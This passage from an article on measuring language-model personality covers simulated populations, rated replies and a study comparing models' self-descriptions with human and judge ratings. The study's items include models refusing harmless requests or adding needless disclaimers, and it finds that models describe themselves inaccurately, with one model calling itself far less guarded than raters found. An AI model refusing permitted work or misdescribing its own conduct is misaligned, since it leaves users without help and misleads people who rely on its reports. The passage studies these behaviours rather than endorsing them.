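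Some of this success is built into the method, because the five numbers come from people's answers to all 50 items, including the 20 test items, and the simulated population copies the human correlations between traits. So the researchers also gave the simulated people questionnaires that were not used in training. Conscientiousness was the best predictor of grit, as it is in people. However, openness correlated with grit at 0.37 in the simulated sample and only 0.08 in the human one, so the tendency for all desirable qualities to correlate remained.

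This approach avoids having to describe a personality in words, though the items and the instruction still have to be worded. It can't reveal the model's own personality, because it trains the model to reproduce human answer patterns. It also wouldn't settle whether the model stereotypes a group. To simulate South Koreans, a researcher would have to supply their trait scores, so any difference from Americans would already be in the input.

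### Rating what models write

The most direct alternative to self-description is to rate a model's ordinary replies. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) is an open-source toolkit for measuring the traits that models exhibit. It was motivated partly by an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that drew complaints for its wordy, emoji-filled replies. Users notice traits like these, but Big Five items don't cover them.

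Contreras directly compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of their replies. The questionnaire had 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, so the objection that the items were written for people doesn't apply. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times, and their answers formed five consistent dimensions: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three judge models rated all 2,500.

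| Dimension | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while the raters placed it slightly above average. With only 25 models, each correlation is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 0.3 to 0.4. The average correlation is more precise, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Better items therefore made the questionnaire more coherent but no better at predicting how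 the models behaved.

Contreras measured the same tendencies with rating items and with short scenarios, and the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models (r = −0.07).

Scores from rated replies can depend on which requests are chosen, just as questionnaire scores can depend on wording, and 20 requests are a small sample of what people ask. Judge models cost less than human raters, but their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. On responsiveness, judge models' ratings agreed with the models' self-descriptions much more than human ratings did. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), but it suggests that judge ratings and self-descriptions may reflect an idea of helpfulness that people don't share. A study that checked self-descriptions against judge ratings could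 therefore confirm a score that human readers would reject.

### What a report of a score should state

Whichever method they choose, researchers should publish the complete prompt, including any standing instruction, the answer options, the order of the items and whether the model could see its earlier answers. They should also report the exact model version, the language, how they extracted the answers and the sampling temperature. Readers need the temperature because they can't know in advance whether it affected the scores. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found that it affected neuroticism and extraversion, whereas the study with the three OpenAI models found that it hardly changed the averages.

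Researchers should also state how many wordings they used and how far the scores varied between them. Suppose a model averages 3.40 on extraversion over ten wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between wordings and 0.05 between runs of the same prompt. Three ranges could accompany that score:

| What the range describes | 95% range |
|---|---|
| The average for one wording, from 100 runs | 3.39 to 3.41 |
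| The average over wordings of this kind | 3.22 to 3.58 |
| The score another researcher would get with one new wording | about 2.8 to 4.0 |

Reporting only the first range would make the score look very precise. The third range is the right one for comparing the score with a figure from another paper.

A report should also give the number of forward- and reverse-keyed items and the raw mean of each set, so that readers can separate the trait from response bias. A claim that the model will behave in an outgoing way also requires ratings of the model's behavior, and people should check at least some of those ratings.

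A report that makes claims about a group should also give the gap between the two groups under each template, not just the average gap, and each group's raw forward and reverse means. It should show the same figures for a neutral persona and for several personas with unrelated attributes. Calling the gap a stereotype also requires data on what people believe about the groups.
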